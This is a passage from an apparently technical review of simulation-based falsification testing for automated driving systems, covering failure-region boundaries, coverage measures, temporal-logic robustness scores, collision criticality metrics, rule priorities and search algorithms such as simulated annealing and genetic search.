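The argument fails once the sun is included. When the sun climbs from 7.9 to 8.0 degrees straight ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, the delay jumps by one second and the margin drops by 15 metres. The rate of change is unbounded at that point, so a pass at 7.9 degrees does not show that the car would pass at 8.0. Neurohr and colleagues expect such jumps in real systems because machine-learned perception can misclassify its input after a minor change.

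Decisions such as whether to yield or overtake cause jumps even when perception is perfect. For example, suppose a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic is programmed to go if the next oncoming car is at least 4 seconds away, but the turn actually takes 4.5 seconds. A tester who tried only gaps of 3 and 8 seconds would see two passes, because the car waits at the first and crosses comfortably at the second. It crashes only when the gap is between 4 and 4.5 seconds. Testing more short gaps wouldn't reveal that a failure is near, because a waiting car is equally safe at 2 seconds and at 3.9.

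Bulat and colleagues tested seven agents on left turns of this kind, running each agent three times at each of 11 time gaps. They describe the results as "far from monotone". TFv6 and two other agents collided at easy gaps as well as hard ones. They estimated that TFv6 would cross cleanly more than half the time at gaps above 2.87 seconds, but the uncertainty interval ran from 1.54 to 6.61 seconds, most of the range they tested.

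In another of their scenarios, a vending machine and two waste bins at the edge of an open road blocked the lane to varying depths. TFv6 did not proceed in 20 of 36 runs, including some in which nothing blocked the lane. It passed cleanly in every run only at the greatest depth. A tester who tried the greatest depth first and assumed that TFv6 would also pass the easier cases would have been wrong about most of them.

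In practice, scores seem to vary smoothly only within separate regions of the parameter space. A guided search can follow the scores within one region but miss another entirely. Neurohr and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the search from different starting points and with different step lengths.

### Tracing the edge of the failure region

In ordinary testing, boundary values are inputs at the edge of a class, such as 50 and 51 km/h for the speed warning. Testers try them because programmers often write "at least" where they meant "more than". Testers can find these edges in the requirement. In falsification, the corresponding boundary is the edge of the failure region, where the robustness value is zero, and nobody knows in advance where it is.

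A requirement can be a poor guide to where a system's behaviour changes. Bulat and colleagues parked two cars on either side of a lane and narrowed the gap between them from 3.64 metres to zero. The ego vehicle was 1.84 metres wide, and after adding allowances for mirrors and clearance, they classed any gap of 2.30 metres or more as passable. The agents needed wider gaps to pass cleanly: about 2.84 metres for TFv6, 3.14 for a rule-based autopilot and 3.38 for an agent called SimLingo. SimLingo also drove into every narrower gap, including the closed one. Because repeated runs can differ, the team placed each boundary at the width where the estimated probability of a clean pass crosses one half.

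A search can find a point on the edge by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval that has a failure at one end and a pass at the other. In the emergency-brake example, with the sun in the glare window and a speed of 15 m/s, the car fails with the pedestrian at 30 metres and passes at 60. Bisection then gives a pass at 45, a fail at 37.5, passes at 41.3 and 39.4, and a fail at 38.4. These five extra runs shrink the interval from 30 metres to less than one. Using the robustness values makes the search faster. The margin is −8.6 metres with the pedestrian at 30 metres and +21.4 metres at 60, and a straight line between these values crosses zero at 38.6 metres. This is the exact edge because the margin changes linearly with distance.

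To trace the rest of the edge, the search lowers the speed slightly and tests points near the last one. Near 15 m/s, the critical distance shrinks by about 3.6 metres for each 1 m/s reduction in speed, so extrapolating to 14 m/s gives 34.9 metres, close to the true value of 35.0. The search can continue this way down to about 12.5 m/s, where the edge reaches the end of the distance range. The finished curve is more useful to an engineer than a single counterexample because it shows how much slower the car would have to drive in glare.

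Bisection needs a known failure to start from, and each search finds only one boundary between passing and failing values. In the left-turn example, gaps of 3 and 8 seconds both pass, so bisection could not start from them.

### Whether the list covers the road

The third premise concerns the list of scenarios and their ranges. Neurohr and colleagues see weaknesses in both of the usual ways to compile it. Experts can work systematically, but they cannot guarantee completeness or explore every combination of circumstances. Recorded traffic helps only if the relevant hazards show up in the data and the recording sites resemble the places where the vehicle will drive. Recordings from a north–south motorway, for example, would contain little driving straight into a rising sun. A list can also go out of date as new kinds of vehicle appear, traffic laws change, or human drivers adapt to automated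 cars.

Few testers would think to list a vending machine at the edge of a lane. Bulat and colleagues put one there, always leaving at least 2.32 metres for the car, which is 1.84 metres wide. TFv6, SimLingo, BridgeDrive and the rule-based autopilot each hit it in all 36 of their runs. TFv6 and BridgeDrive were trained on the autopilot's driving, so the three may share a weakness.

Regulators and standards bodies have responded by specifying parts of the list themselves. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, applies to automated lane-keeping systems for motorways and requires them to avoid every reasonably preventable collision. An annex gives guidance on three critical situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes. The regulation uses simulated drivers to decide which collisions are preventable. In *Driver models for the definition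 of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, the EU's Joint Research Centre describes two models that reproduce how a driver reacts to an emergency over the next few moments. The models therefore divide the parameter space into a part where the system must avoid the accident and a part where it only has to reduce the severity.

The same idea applies to the emergency brake. Suppose the reference driver is not dazzled, reacts in 1.2 seconds and brakes as hard as the system does. At 15 m/s this driver needs 34.1 metres to stop, while the system needs 38.6 metres in glare. A collision would count against the system if the pedestrian appeared between 34.1 and 38.6 metres ahead, but not if the pedestrian appeared closer, even though the injuries would be no less severe.

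ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) gives broader guidance on scenario-based safety evaluation but applies only to limited-access highways. It treats parameter ranges mainly as a question of evidence. Its annexes cover how to vary parameters, how to divide the test space, and how much traffic data is enough to set a range. Another annex describes constrained random testing to find unknown critical scenarios, which would be unnecessary if the list of scenarios were complete. The European Union also sets parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities use during the approval of fully automated vehicles.

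Testers can also use traffic data to find which values are common and run most tests with those. Neurohr and colleagues object that this makes sense only if a scenario's probability reflects its relevance to safety, but unlikely combinations of values can be critical.

### Measuring how much a test set covers

Coverage measures how well a set of tests fills a space, and its value depends on what the tester counts. According to iTeh's *Road vehicles*, a summary of the newer standard ISO 34505, testers should measure coverage against the system's requirements, its operational design domain and the test criteria.

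For continuous parameters, Viswanadha and colleagues used ε-coverage, the smallest radius ε at which balls around all the tested points fill the whole parameter space. A large ε means that the tests left a large gap. In a scenario where an oncoming car drifted into Apollo's lane, a Halton sequence achieved an ε of 0.9 with 76 runs, while a guided sampler that concentrated on failures had an ε of 50 after 53 runs. The guided sampler found violations of the minimum-distance rule in 47 of its runs, compared with 30 for the Halton sequence, but in most of the other scenarios it found no more violations than the Halton sequence did.

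The measure leaves out discrete choices such as the lane, and it counts parts of the space where no valid simulation exists. Unless the tester rescales the units, it also counts one metre as much as one degree. Even a small ε does not guarantee that the tests will include a failure unless the tester knows how small a failure region can be. That size can be calculated for the emergency-brake example only because its failure region is already known. With speed in metres per second, distance in metres and angles in degrees, a ball of radius 1 just fits inside the region, so any test set with an ε of 1 or less must include a counterexample, while a set with an ε of 5 could miss them all.

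Putze and colleagues instead measure variety in the road users' trajectories. They combine the distances between pairs of trajectories into one score for a whole set of scenarios. Their approach suits scenarios defined by constraints, which may have no explicit parameter space to fill. However, when an outside system drives the ego vehicle, the vehicle's trajectory is known only after the simulation.

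ScenicRules applies a coverage measure to the choice of Scenic programs. Its generator builds the programs from a list of manoeuvres and relative positions, which allows more than a million combinations with up to three other road users. For scenes with two other vehicles and one pedestrian, ScenicRules describes each program by seven entries: the ego vehicle's manoeuvre, and a position and a manoeuvre for each of the other three road users. This gave 3,232 feasible encodings, from which 100 were chosen.

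They compared encodings by Hamming distance, the number of entries that differ. Since the order of the other road users is arbitrary, they took the smallest count over all orderings. The selection algorithm, k-center greedy, repeatedly adds the encoding farthest from everything chosen so far. After it had chosen 100 encodings, each of the remaining 3,132 was within a distance of 2 of at least one of them. The 100 also included every manoeuvre, every relative position, and every feasible pairing of the two for the other vehicles.

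This shows that the 100 programs are well spread over the generator's vocabulary, but not that the system under test would behave similarly in two programs that differ in two entries. If the ego vehicle and an oncoming car both drive straight on, their paths never cross. If the ego vehicle turns left instead, their paths cross, although the Hamming distance between the two programs is only 1. The seven entries also do not record speeds, weather or the layout of the junction.

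The idea comes from machine learning, where a selected subset of training data is good if a model trained on it performs about as well as one trained on all the data. The corresponding check here would be to test whether the unselected programs fail in new ways, but ScenicRules tests only the selected ones. It also searches each program with 30 simulations and adds 27 programs based on near-accidents, because ordinary manoeuvres leave out events such as a car ahead braking with full force.

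### Coverage that starts from the rule

Even a thousand runs can't test a rule for overtaking bicycles if the ego vehicle never overtakes one. In *STADA*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) therefore start from the specification. They separate each rule into a precondition, which states when the rule applies, and a postcondition, which states what the vehicle must then do. Their tool finds the distinct ways to satisfy the precondition. For example, it splits "A or B" into three cases: A alone, B alone, and both.

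One rule's precondition is that the ego vehicle begins to follow another car too closely. This means that the vehicles are too close, they are in the same lane, and the ego vehicle is behind. Beforehand, at least one of these three conditions must be false, which allows seven combinations of true and false conditions, four of them physically possible. For each of the four, STADA uses Scenic to set up a starting scene, plans routes that should bring about the precondition, and runs the simulation in CARLA.

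Saha and colleagues measure coverage at three levels: the share of all these cases that occurred, the share of cases in which exactly one condition changed, and whether the precondition was ever met. They tested two driving agents on rules taken from Virginia traffic law. With 80 simulations, STADA produced 12 of the 15 feasible cases for each agent. The best alternative, which filled the map with ten times as many randomly placed vehicles, produced 5. STADA exceeded that total after 10 to 12 simulations.

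One of the missing cases required the ego vehicle to overtake another vehicle through the opposing lane. STADA planned routes that overtook it, but both agents stayed behind the other vehicle.

The cases are also close to equivalence classes again. STADA ran four simulations for each case and did not search within a case for a violation, so its 80% measures the share of relevant situations that arose, not how well the agents handled them. All the runs used one map in clear noon weather, so an agent blinded by low sun could have reached the same figure.

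## Turning a safety requirement into a number

A pass or fail verdict is enough to recognise a counterexample, but it can't guide a search towards the first one. The first two emergency-brake runs both passed, and only their margins, 28.7 and 6.4 metres, show that the second came nearer to a collision. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) make the same point in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, using a car that must stay below 120 km/h for 30 seconds. If two runs both pass, the search should continue from the one with the higher top speed, so it needs that speed as well as the verdict.

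### Signal temporal logic

Testers often write specifications in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. Its grammar, as *ScenicRules* sets it out, is short:

```
φ ::= f(x) > 0  |  not φ  |  φ and φ  |  φ until[a,b] φ
```

The smallest formula compares a quantity with a number. "Distance > 2.5", for instance, is the same as "distance − 2.5 > 0". Larger formulas combine smaller ones, and [a,b] is a time interval. The other familiar words follow from these. "Eventually φ" means that φ becomes true at some moment in the interval, and "always φ" means that "not φ" never does. Each form has a rule for computing its robustness value:

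| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| f(x) > 0 | f(x) at the current moment |
| not φ | The value of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | The smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | The larger of the two values |
| always φ | The minimum of φ's value over the interval |
| eventually φ | The maximum of φ's value over the interval |
| φ until ψ | At each moment, the smaller of ψ's value then and φ's lowest value before then; the maximum of these |

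As with the braking margin, a negative value means a violation. At exactly zero the number leaves the question open.

Take an invented trace of a car closing in on a slower one, with one reading per second:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 14.0 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Speed (m/s) | 12 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Distance − 2.5 | 11.5 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

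For "distance always above 2.5 m", the robustness value is the minimum of the last row, +0.4, so the car kept the rule by a margin of 40 centimetres. For "distance eventually above 10 m", it would be the maximum of distance − 10, or +4.

Many real requirements are conditional. "Whenever the distance is below 5 m, the speed must be below 8 m/s" is equivalent to "always, the distance is at least 5 m or the speed is below 8 m/s". At each second the score is the larger of distance − 5 and 8 − speed, which gives 9, 4, 0.5, 2, 4 and 4. The minimum is 0.5, at two seconds. The car was then doing 9 m/s, but the speed limit did not apply because the distance was 5.5 m, only half a metre above the threshold.

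### Where the score misleads

The minimum depends only on the worst moment, so a car that stayed 2.9 metres behind the other for the full five seconds would also score +0.4. The alternative is to add up the scores over time. In *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, Lidén Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019) tested an additive version on a set of benchmark models. Whether it worked better than the minimum depended on the model and the specification.

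The choice of units can also distort the score. Zhang and colleagues consider the requirement that whenever the engine runs above 4,000 rpm, the car must be going faster than 20 km/h. The score at each moment is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. With the engine at 3,000 rpm, the first term is 1,000, so the score is the same at 10 km/h as at 60. This score guides the search towards higher engine speeds but not towards keeping the car slow, and a violation needs both. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would make the imbalance 60 times worse without changing anything about the car. The rule about distance and speed above has the same fault on a smaller scale, since it compares half a metre with a few metres per second. According to Zhang and colleagues, no fixed way of combining the two numbers seems to solve this problem. Their method picks one part of the requirement to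 work on at a time, and a change of units hardly affected its results.

Distance also stops changing at contact. The emergency brake's margin falls to −8.6 metres only because the formula computes where the car would have stopped if the pedestrian had not been there. A simulator that logs the gap between car and pedestrian would record zero for every collision. Impact speed can still rank collisions. For a car travelling at 15 m/s in glare, the impact speed is about 3 m/s if the pedestrian appears 38 metres ahead, about 7 m/s at 35 metres, and about 11 m/s at 30 metres. But impact speed is zero for every pass, so it can't guide a search to the first collision. A tester who wants a single score for finding and ranking collisions can use the distance when there is no collision and the negative of the impact speed when there is one.

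*ScenicRules* scores collisions by kinetic energy. When the ego vehicle hits a pedestrian, the score is the energy the car loses plus the energy the pedestrian gains. The benchmark's rule about staying on the road scores the area of the car outside the road. That area stops growing once the whole car has left the road, so the score also includes the square of the car's distance from the road, which keeps growing as the car moves farther away.

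The example rules in the ScenicRules documentation use violation scores, in which a larger number is worse and zero means the vehicle kept the rule. These scores can rank failures, but a near miss and a comfortable pass both score zero.

### Time to collision and its relatives

Road-safety researchers were grading near misses long before anyone tested automated vehicles. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces their most common measure, time to collision, to work by Hayward in 1972. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, define it as

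TTC(t) = min { s ≥ 0 : d(p₁(t + s), p₂(t + s)) = 0 },

where p₁ and p₂ are the predicted positions of two road users and d is the distance between them. If the prediction contains no collision, the value is infinite.

For a car driving straight at something, time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. The emergency-brake car at 15 m/s with a pedestrian 30 metres ahead has a time to collision of 2 seconds with or without glare, though it stops without glare and crashes with it. The two cases differ in the deceleration the car needs when its brakes come on. Without glare it has 22.5 metres left and needs 5 m/s². With glare it has 7.5 metres left and needs 15 m/s², more than twice what its brakes can deliver.

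Time to collision also depends on how the tester predicts motion. If the tester assumes that both vehicles keep a constant speed, a car one metre behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to collision. Westhofen and colleagues point out that the value is also infinite in many scenes at junctions, because two moving points rarely reach the same spot at the same instant, even when their paths cross. Post-encroachment time, a measure for crossing traffic, is the interval between one road user leaving the shared patch of road and the other entering it. A monitor can compute it only after the event, which is fine for scoring a finished trace.

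In their tests of Apollo, Viswanadha and colleagues reduced the junction problem by predicting when the centres of two road users would come within 5 metres of each other instead of when they would touch, which turns the definition into a quadratic equation in time. The specification required the earlier solution to be at least 2 seconds away, unless both solutions lay in the past. In the scenario with a crossing pedestrian, 54 of 61 runs sampled with a Halton sequence broke this rule. The team also saw Apollo disregard pedestrians entirely, so the violations here reflected a real fault.

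Time to collision changes at every step, so a tester must still reduce it to one number per run, usually the minimum. Other options are the total time spent below a threshold, or that time weighted by how far below the threshold the value fell. Westhofen and colleagues think nobody can yet name a best choice, and recommend using several measures together.

The choice of measure can make a large difference to how runs are rated. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 108 runs in which another vehicle cut in front of a car driven by Autoware. None ended in a collision, so a pass-or-fail collision test would give them all the same result. On a five-step scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative, 98 runs were rated ultra-conservative by minimum time to collision, but only 20 were by a measure based on the gap between the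 vehicles.

### Ranking requirements that conflict

In Austin, a scooter rider fell from the bike lane into the path of a Waymo car, which swerved and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. *ScenicRules* opens with this case because the car could not both keep its lane and avoid the rider. A specification that joins the two requirements with "and" would count the swerve as a failure, even though the car was right to swerve.

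Censi and colleagues devised the *rulebook*, a directed graph that records which requirements take priority. Each node is a rule, with an arrow to each less important rule. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) added rulebooks to VerifAI in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*. They count run A as worse than run B if, for every rule on which B scores worse, A scores worse on some more important rule.

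The result is a partial order, so some pairs have no ranking. Suppose "no collision" outranks "left clearance" and "right clearance", but nobody has ranked the two clearances against each other. If one run passes too close to a car on the left and another passes too close to one on the right, neither run is worse. The comparison function described in ScenicRules' *Rulebooks* returns "noncomparable" for such a pair. If the first run also ends in a collision, it is worse than the second.

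ScenicRules combines a run's rule violations into a single number, the *error value*. Each rule has the weight 2^m, where m is the number of rules that rank below it, and the error value is the sum of the weights of the broken rules. In the benchmark's example of four rules, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1, because the last two have no rules below them. A run that breaks "no collision" and "right clearance" scores 2³ + 2⁰ = 9. The powers of two guarantee that breaking a rule adds more to the error value than breaking every rule below it. In the example, breaking "no collision" adds 8, while breaking the other three rules adds 6.

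The sum doesn't depend on how badly a run broke each rule, so a scrape and a full-speed crash both add 8. It also ranks rules that the rulebook leaves unranked. A rule with three others below it gets a weight of 8 and a rule with none below it gets 1, even if the rulebook doesn't rank the two against each other.

Keeping requirements separate can help the search. In one VerifAI experiment, the ego vehicle and several others approached a four-way junction, and five rules each required it to stay at least 5 metres from a different one of them. When the team merged the rules so that only breaking all five counted as a failure, a cross-entropy search found no counterexample. In STL the merged requirement is an "or", so its score is the largest of the five margins and does not change when the four vehicles with smaller margins come dangerously close. When the team kept the rules separate, ranked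 them by priority and used a bandit sampler designed for several objectives, it found violations of four of the five rules, and of all five when it ran simulations in parallel. The sampler changed along with the scoring, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### Nineteen rules and two driving agents

*ScenicRules* applies these ideas on a larger scale. Its 19 rules cover collisions, staying on the road and on the correct side of it, time to collision, clearances, slowing down for pedestrians, the speed limit, lane position, progress to the destination and passenger comfort. Nineteen rules allow more than 10³⁵ partial orders, so *ScenicRules* sorts the rules into seven groups and ranks the groups, with safety-critical rules first. A user can move a group in the ranking, for example to let an ambulance put progress ahead of driving on the correct side.

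To check the ranking, the team used a public dataset in which people compared pairs of trajectories in 92 driving situations. The rulebook, without the progress and comfort rules, chose the same trajectory as the majority in 80.9% of pairs, and in 81.8% after the team tuned the thresholds. A random forest trained on the data reached 82.3%. The typical annotator agreed with the consensus only about 84% of the time, which left little room for improvement. Re-ranking the groups separately for each situation raised agreement to about 86%, but fitting the order to people's answers would tend to raise agreement anyway.

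The definition of a rule, as well as its rank, affected the choices made with the rulebook. Scoring clearance by its sum over time instead of its value at the worst moment changed 6 choices. Checking whether only the car's centre, instead of its whole outline, was on the correct side of the road changed 69 choices.

The team then used the MetaDrive simulator to test two agents, a rule-based planner that follows a given path and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Each agent drove 6,810 concrete scenarios, 30 for each of the team's 200 ordinary and 27 near-accident programs.

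| Scenarios | Agent | Counterexamples | Average error value | Combinations of broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, vehicles only | Rule-based | 76.6% | 0.127 | 168 |
| Ordinary, vehicles only | Learned | 96.9% | 0.134 | 205 |
| Ordinary, with pedestrians | Rule-based | 86.4% | 0.124 | 291 |
| Ordinary, with pedestrians | Learned | 97.7% | 0.161 | 350 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Rule-based | 99.3% | 0.470 | 144 |
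| Near-accident, vehicles only | Learned | 96.5% | 0.252 | 100 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Rule-based | 98.0% | 0.265 | 32 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Learned | 92.7% | 0.105 | 40 |

The error values here run from 0, for no broken rules, to 1, for all of them.

A run counts as a counterexample if it breaks any single rule, so a counterexample rate of 76.6 to 99.3% does not mean the agent crashes nearly every time. The Austin swerve would count, and an uncomfortable stop might. Some of the rules have no natural pass mark. Lane centring, for example, means keeping the car's total deviation from the centre line as small as possible, so somebody has to choose a threshold before a car can break the rule.

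The error values are more informative. The low averages in ordinary traffic suggest that in many of the counterexamples the agents broke only low-ranked rules. In the near-accidents without pedestrians, the two agents have almost the same counterexample rate, but the rule-based planner's average error value is nearly twice as high. The rate at which each agent broke the safety-critical rules would be a more useful main figure to report.

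Viswanadha and colleagues' tests of Apollo have the same weakness. One of their rules required the car to move at least 11 metres, mainly to check that Apollo was communicating with the simulator, so a violation could mean that connection had failed. Another required the centres of two vehicles to stay more than 5 metres apart. Apollo broke that rule in all 103 runs of a scenario in which it had to park between two cars, where keeping that distance would be hard.

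### Which counterexamples matter

A collision is uninformative if better software could not have prevented it. At 15 m/s, the car needs 16.1 metres to stop even if the emergency brake reacts instantly, so it would hit a pedestrian 10 metres ahead. The distance range of 30 to 60 metres excludes such cases.

The problem is worse when the search also controls how other road users move, because it can succeed by having them ram the ego vehicle. *AuthSim* (2025) calls such collisions "meaningless" because they reveal nothing about the ego vehicle's driving. Some generators, such as *Dynasto* (2026), therefore reward an attacking vehicle only for valid failures. Judging validity by eye is unreliable. *MARL-OT* (2025) describes a car that seemed to be blocking the ego vehicle on purpose but, according to the log, had slowed because two other vehicles had crashed in front of it.

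Physical limits are easier to check. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how often an attacking vehicle exceeded plausible limits, such as 7 m/s² of acceleration or braking and 3 m/s² sideways. The vehicle exceeded them in 73% of time steps with a rule-based interceptor, 36% with an earlier generator, STRIVE, and 0.04% with their own generator, CARS.

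It is harder to decide whether the ego vehicle is to blame for a collision. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses simple rules from the nuPlan benchmark. The ego vehicle is at fault if it drives into a stationary vehicle or one ahead of it. It is not at fault if it was standing still, or if another vehicle hit it from behind, unless it was changing lanes. A program can apply these rules to any trace, but a car that braked hard for no reason and got hit from behind would also count as not at fault. Another option is to choose a scenario where blame is never in question. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* mentions a study whose scenario could produce only rear-end collisions caused by the ego vehicle.

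Most recent work instead checks whether the collision was avoidable. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly before impact, the car had 5 metres of free space to the side or more than v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres ahead, where v is its speed in m/s. At 15 m/s, that distance is 18.8 metres. The formula allows no reaction time, so it errs towards classing collisions as avoidable. The share of avoidable collisions still ranged from 39.8% with CARLA's built-in autopilot to 84.1% with a learned controller in the same setup.

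A stricter test is to ask, as UN Regulation 157 does, whether a reference driver would have avoided the collision. To find out, Xiao and colleagues replay the other vehicle's motion exactly and let the reference driver control the ego vehicle's speed along its original path. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes four such drivers:

- The simplest comes from a clause in the regulation. It brakes at 6 m/s², 0.35 seconds after the time to collision falls below a threshold that depends on speed.
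- The regulation's "careful and competent" driver first lifts off the accelerator, slowing at 0.4 m/s², and then takes about 0.6 seconds to build up to 7.59 m/s².
- The Fuzzy Safety Model starts to brake as soon as either of two risk scores rises above zero, and brakes harder as the risk grows.
- Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) sets constraints that keep a car safe as long as certain assumptions about other road users hold.

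Whether a collision counts against the system depends on which driver model it is compared with. Of the collisions that CARS generated in urban traffic, the Fuzzy Safety Model would have avoided 88.7%, the careful and competent driver 79.7%, and RSS 97.1%. All three models could have avoided 73.8% of the collisions, and 2.2% were unavoidable for all of them. The Fuzzy Safety Model would have avoided only 7.3% of the collisions that STRIVE generated, so nearly all of those would have been weak evidence against the system. On roundabouts, it would have avoided 57.5% of the collisions from CARS, partly because these driver models can only brake, and steering is often the better response there.

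In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) examined the two reference driver models in an annex to Regulation 157. They concluded that one does not behave like the competent and careful driver it is meant to represent, and that the other seems overly careful. An overly careful reference driver avoids more collisions by braking early, so more of the system's collisions count as failures.

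Some researchers discard cases where a collision is unavoidable. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) excluded 141 of 3,730 runs for this reason. Xiao and colleagues likewise call a collision weak evidence if the reference driver crashes too. But a good driver who cannot avoid a crash can still make it less severe, and *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) says a reference driver should use every possible manoeuvre to avoid or mitigate a collision.

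A filter for avoidable collisions would delete the emergency brake's most severe failure in the parameter space. In that run, the car is travelling at 15 m/s with the pedestrian 30 metres ahead, and the dazzled system hits the pedestrian at about 11 m/s. The filter would treat this collision as unavoidable because the undazzled reference driver described earlier also hits the pedestrian, though at about 7.5 m/s and with roughly half the kinetic energy.

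## How the search chooses the next test

Search algorithms differ mainly in how much they keep from earlier runs. A random sampler keeps nothing, simulated annealing keeps one point, and Bayesian optimisation keeps every result. VerifAI offers several of these algorithms through one interface.

### How VerifAI fits together

VerifAI calls the parameter space a *feature space*. A tester can define it with a Scenic program or build it from boxes (continuous ranges) and categories (lists of options). VerifAI's *Basic Usage* builds one for a version of the test with the disabled car and the traffic cones. The car's colour is a box with ranges of 0.5 to 1, 0.25 to 0.75 and 0 to 0.5. If these are the usual red, green and blue values, the middle of the box is a brownish orange. In this version, at least, the tester had already limited the search to colours near the one that hid the cones.

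VerifAI and the simulator run as separate programs linked by a network socket. Because they exchange only parameter values and traces, Dreossi and colleagues could connect different simulators, or several at once. The monitor scores each trace with either a formula in metric temporal logic (which is closely related to STL) or code the tester supplies.

VerifAI can analyse the error table after the search, or use it during the search to direct the sampler. For ordered features such as speed, it uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the counterexamples vary most. For unordered features such as vehicle type, it lists the most frequent values.

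### Sampling without feedback

A random sampler draws each test independently, which leaves gaps. If 100 random points fall on a parameter space divided into 100 equal cells, about 37 cells stay empty.

A Halton sequence fills the gaps by subdividing each parameter's range in a fixed order. For the emergency brake, it could repeatedly halve the speed range, giving 12.5, 11.25, 13.75 and then 10.6 m/s. It would use thirds for distance, giving 40, 50, 33.3 and 43.3 metres, fifths for the sun's elevation and sevenths for its azimuth. Using a different prime number for each parameter keeps the values from rising and falling together.

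With this assignment, the 115th point is the first in the glare window. The car is travelling at 14.0 m/s with the pedestrian 47 metres ahead, and it stops with 12 metres to spare. Without glare it would have had 26 metres to spare, so the run gives a clue that glare brings the car closer to a collision. The sequence does not depend on test results, so point 116 is the same whatever happened at point 115.

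### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing keeps only its current point and, at each step, simulates a nearby one. If the new score is lower, the search moves there. If the score is higher, the search still moves with probability exp(−β × increase), the rule that Corso and colleagues give. For example, if the margin would rise from 10 to 12 metres, the search accepts the move 37% of the time with β = 0.5 but only 2% of the time with β = 2. Practitioners usually raise β gradually, so that the search explores widely at first and later accepts few moves that raise the score.

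The uphill moves let the search leave a local minimum, a point that scores lower than all its neighbours but not lowest overall. They work only if neighbouring points have related scores. In the emergency brake example, the search would soon reach fast cars and nearby pedestrians, because each step that way lowers the margin. Outside the glare window, moving the sun doesn't change the margin, so the search accepts every such move and the sun's position changes at random. With small steps, the search covers the possible sun positions more slowly than independent draws would.

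Another problem is that a step from a point near the limit of a parameter's range may leave the parameter space. The hit-and-run technique prevents this by picking a random direction, calculating the distance to the nearest limit in that direction, and drawing a point within that distance. If the car's speed is already close to its limit of 15 m/s, any direction that raises it allows only a short step, so the other parameters, including the one for the sun, can also change only slightly. A later variant therefore chooses the step size separately for each parameter.

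Dreossi and colleagues listed simulated annealing among the samplers that ignore feedback, but VerifAI's *Search Techniques* lists it as an active sampler, along with cross-entropy and Bayesian optimisation. Simulated annealing is a guided method because its acceptance rule compares two scores.

### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of tests. It selects those with the worst outcomes for the ego vehicle, combines them in pairs (crossover) and changes some values at random (mutation). *CORTEX-AVD* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) applied a genetic algorithm, the most common kind of evolutionary algorithm, to Scenic programs for six junction scenarios. Each test was a list of seven numbers, such as the two vehicles' speeds and starting distances.

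The search ran for 30 generations of 100 tests each. The algorithm built each new generation by repeatedly choosing one of three operations. With probability 0.1 it copied the best test that it had not yet copied, with probability 0.8 it crossed two parents, and with probability 0.1 it mutated a test. Crossover cut both parents' lists at the same place and swapped the ends.

Suppose two emergency-brake tests list speed, distance, sun elevation and relative azimuth. The first is (15, 55, 9°, 100°), with a margin of 31.4 metres, and the second is (11, 32, 40°, 4°), with a margin of 17.9 metres. Cutting both lists before the last number and joining the start of the first to the end of the second produces the child (15, 55, 9°, 4°). This puts the sun in the glare window and reduces the margin to 16.4 metres. However, neither a low sun nor a sun nearly straight ahead affects the score on its own,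 so neither parent was selected for its sun position, and such pairings happen by luck.

In *CORTEX-AVD*, a higher score meant a more dangerous run. A collision added 10 points, and three measures of closeness added up to 4 points each, so any score above 12 meant a collision. Each measure had only five levels, and all runs beyond the outermost threshold scored zero, so the algorithm could not rank them. The seven numbers the search varied included how hard the ego vehicle brakes. The search can therefore cause a collision by weakening the brakes, but such a collision is weak evidence of a fault in the driving software.

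The population can also become too uniform. After enough generations, most tests descend from a few ancestors, so crossover produces near copies and only mutation adds anything new. Corso and colleagues note that evolutionary algorithms are not guaranteed to converge but can be effective in very large parameter spaces.

NSGA-II is a widely used genetic algorithm that handles several scores without adding them up. Take four runs and their closest distances to a pedestrian and a cyclist:

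| Run | To pedestrian (m) | To cyclist (m) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 3 |
| C | 7 | 8 |
| D | 3 | 10 |

Run A came closer than D to both people, and B came closer than C to both. Neither A nor B beats the other on both scores, so they share the first rank, and C and D share the second. NSGA-II selects parents in small tournaments, which the better-ranked test wins. If the ranks are equal, the test whose scores are farther from its neighbours' scores wins, which preserves variety. After crossover and mutation, the algorithm pools parents and children and keeps the better half, so a good test stays in the population until enough better ones replace it. The ranking separates tests less well as scores are added. With 19 rules, for example, almost every run is the worst on some rule or combination of rules, so most of the population ends up in the first rank.

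### Cross-entropy sampling

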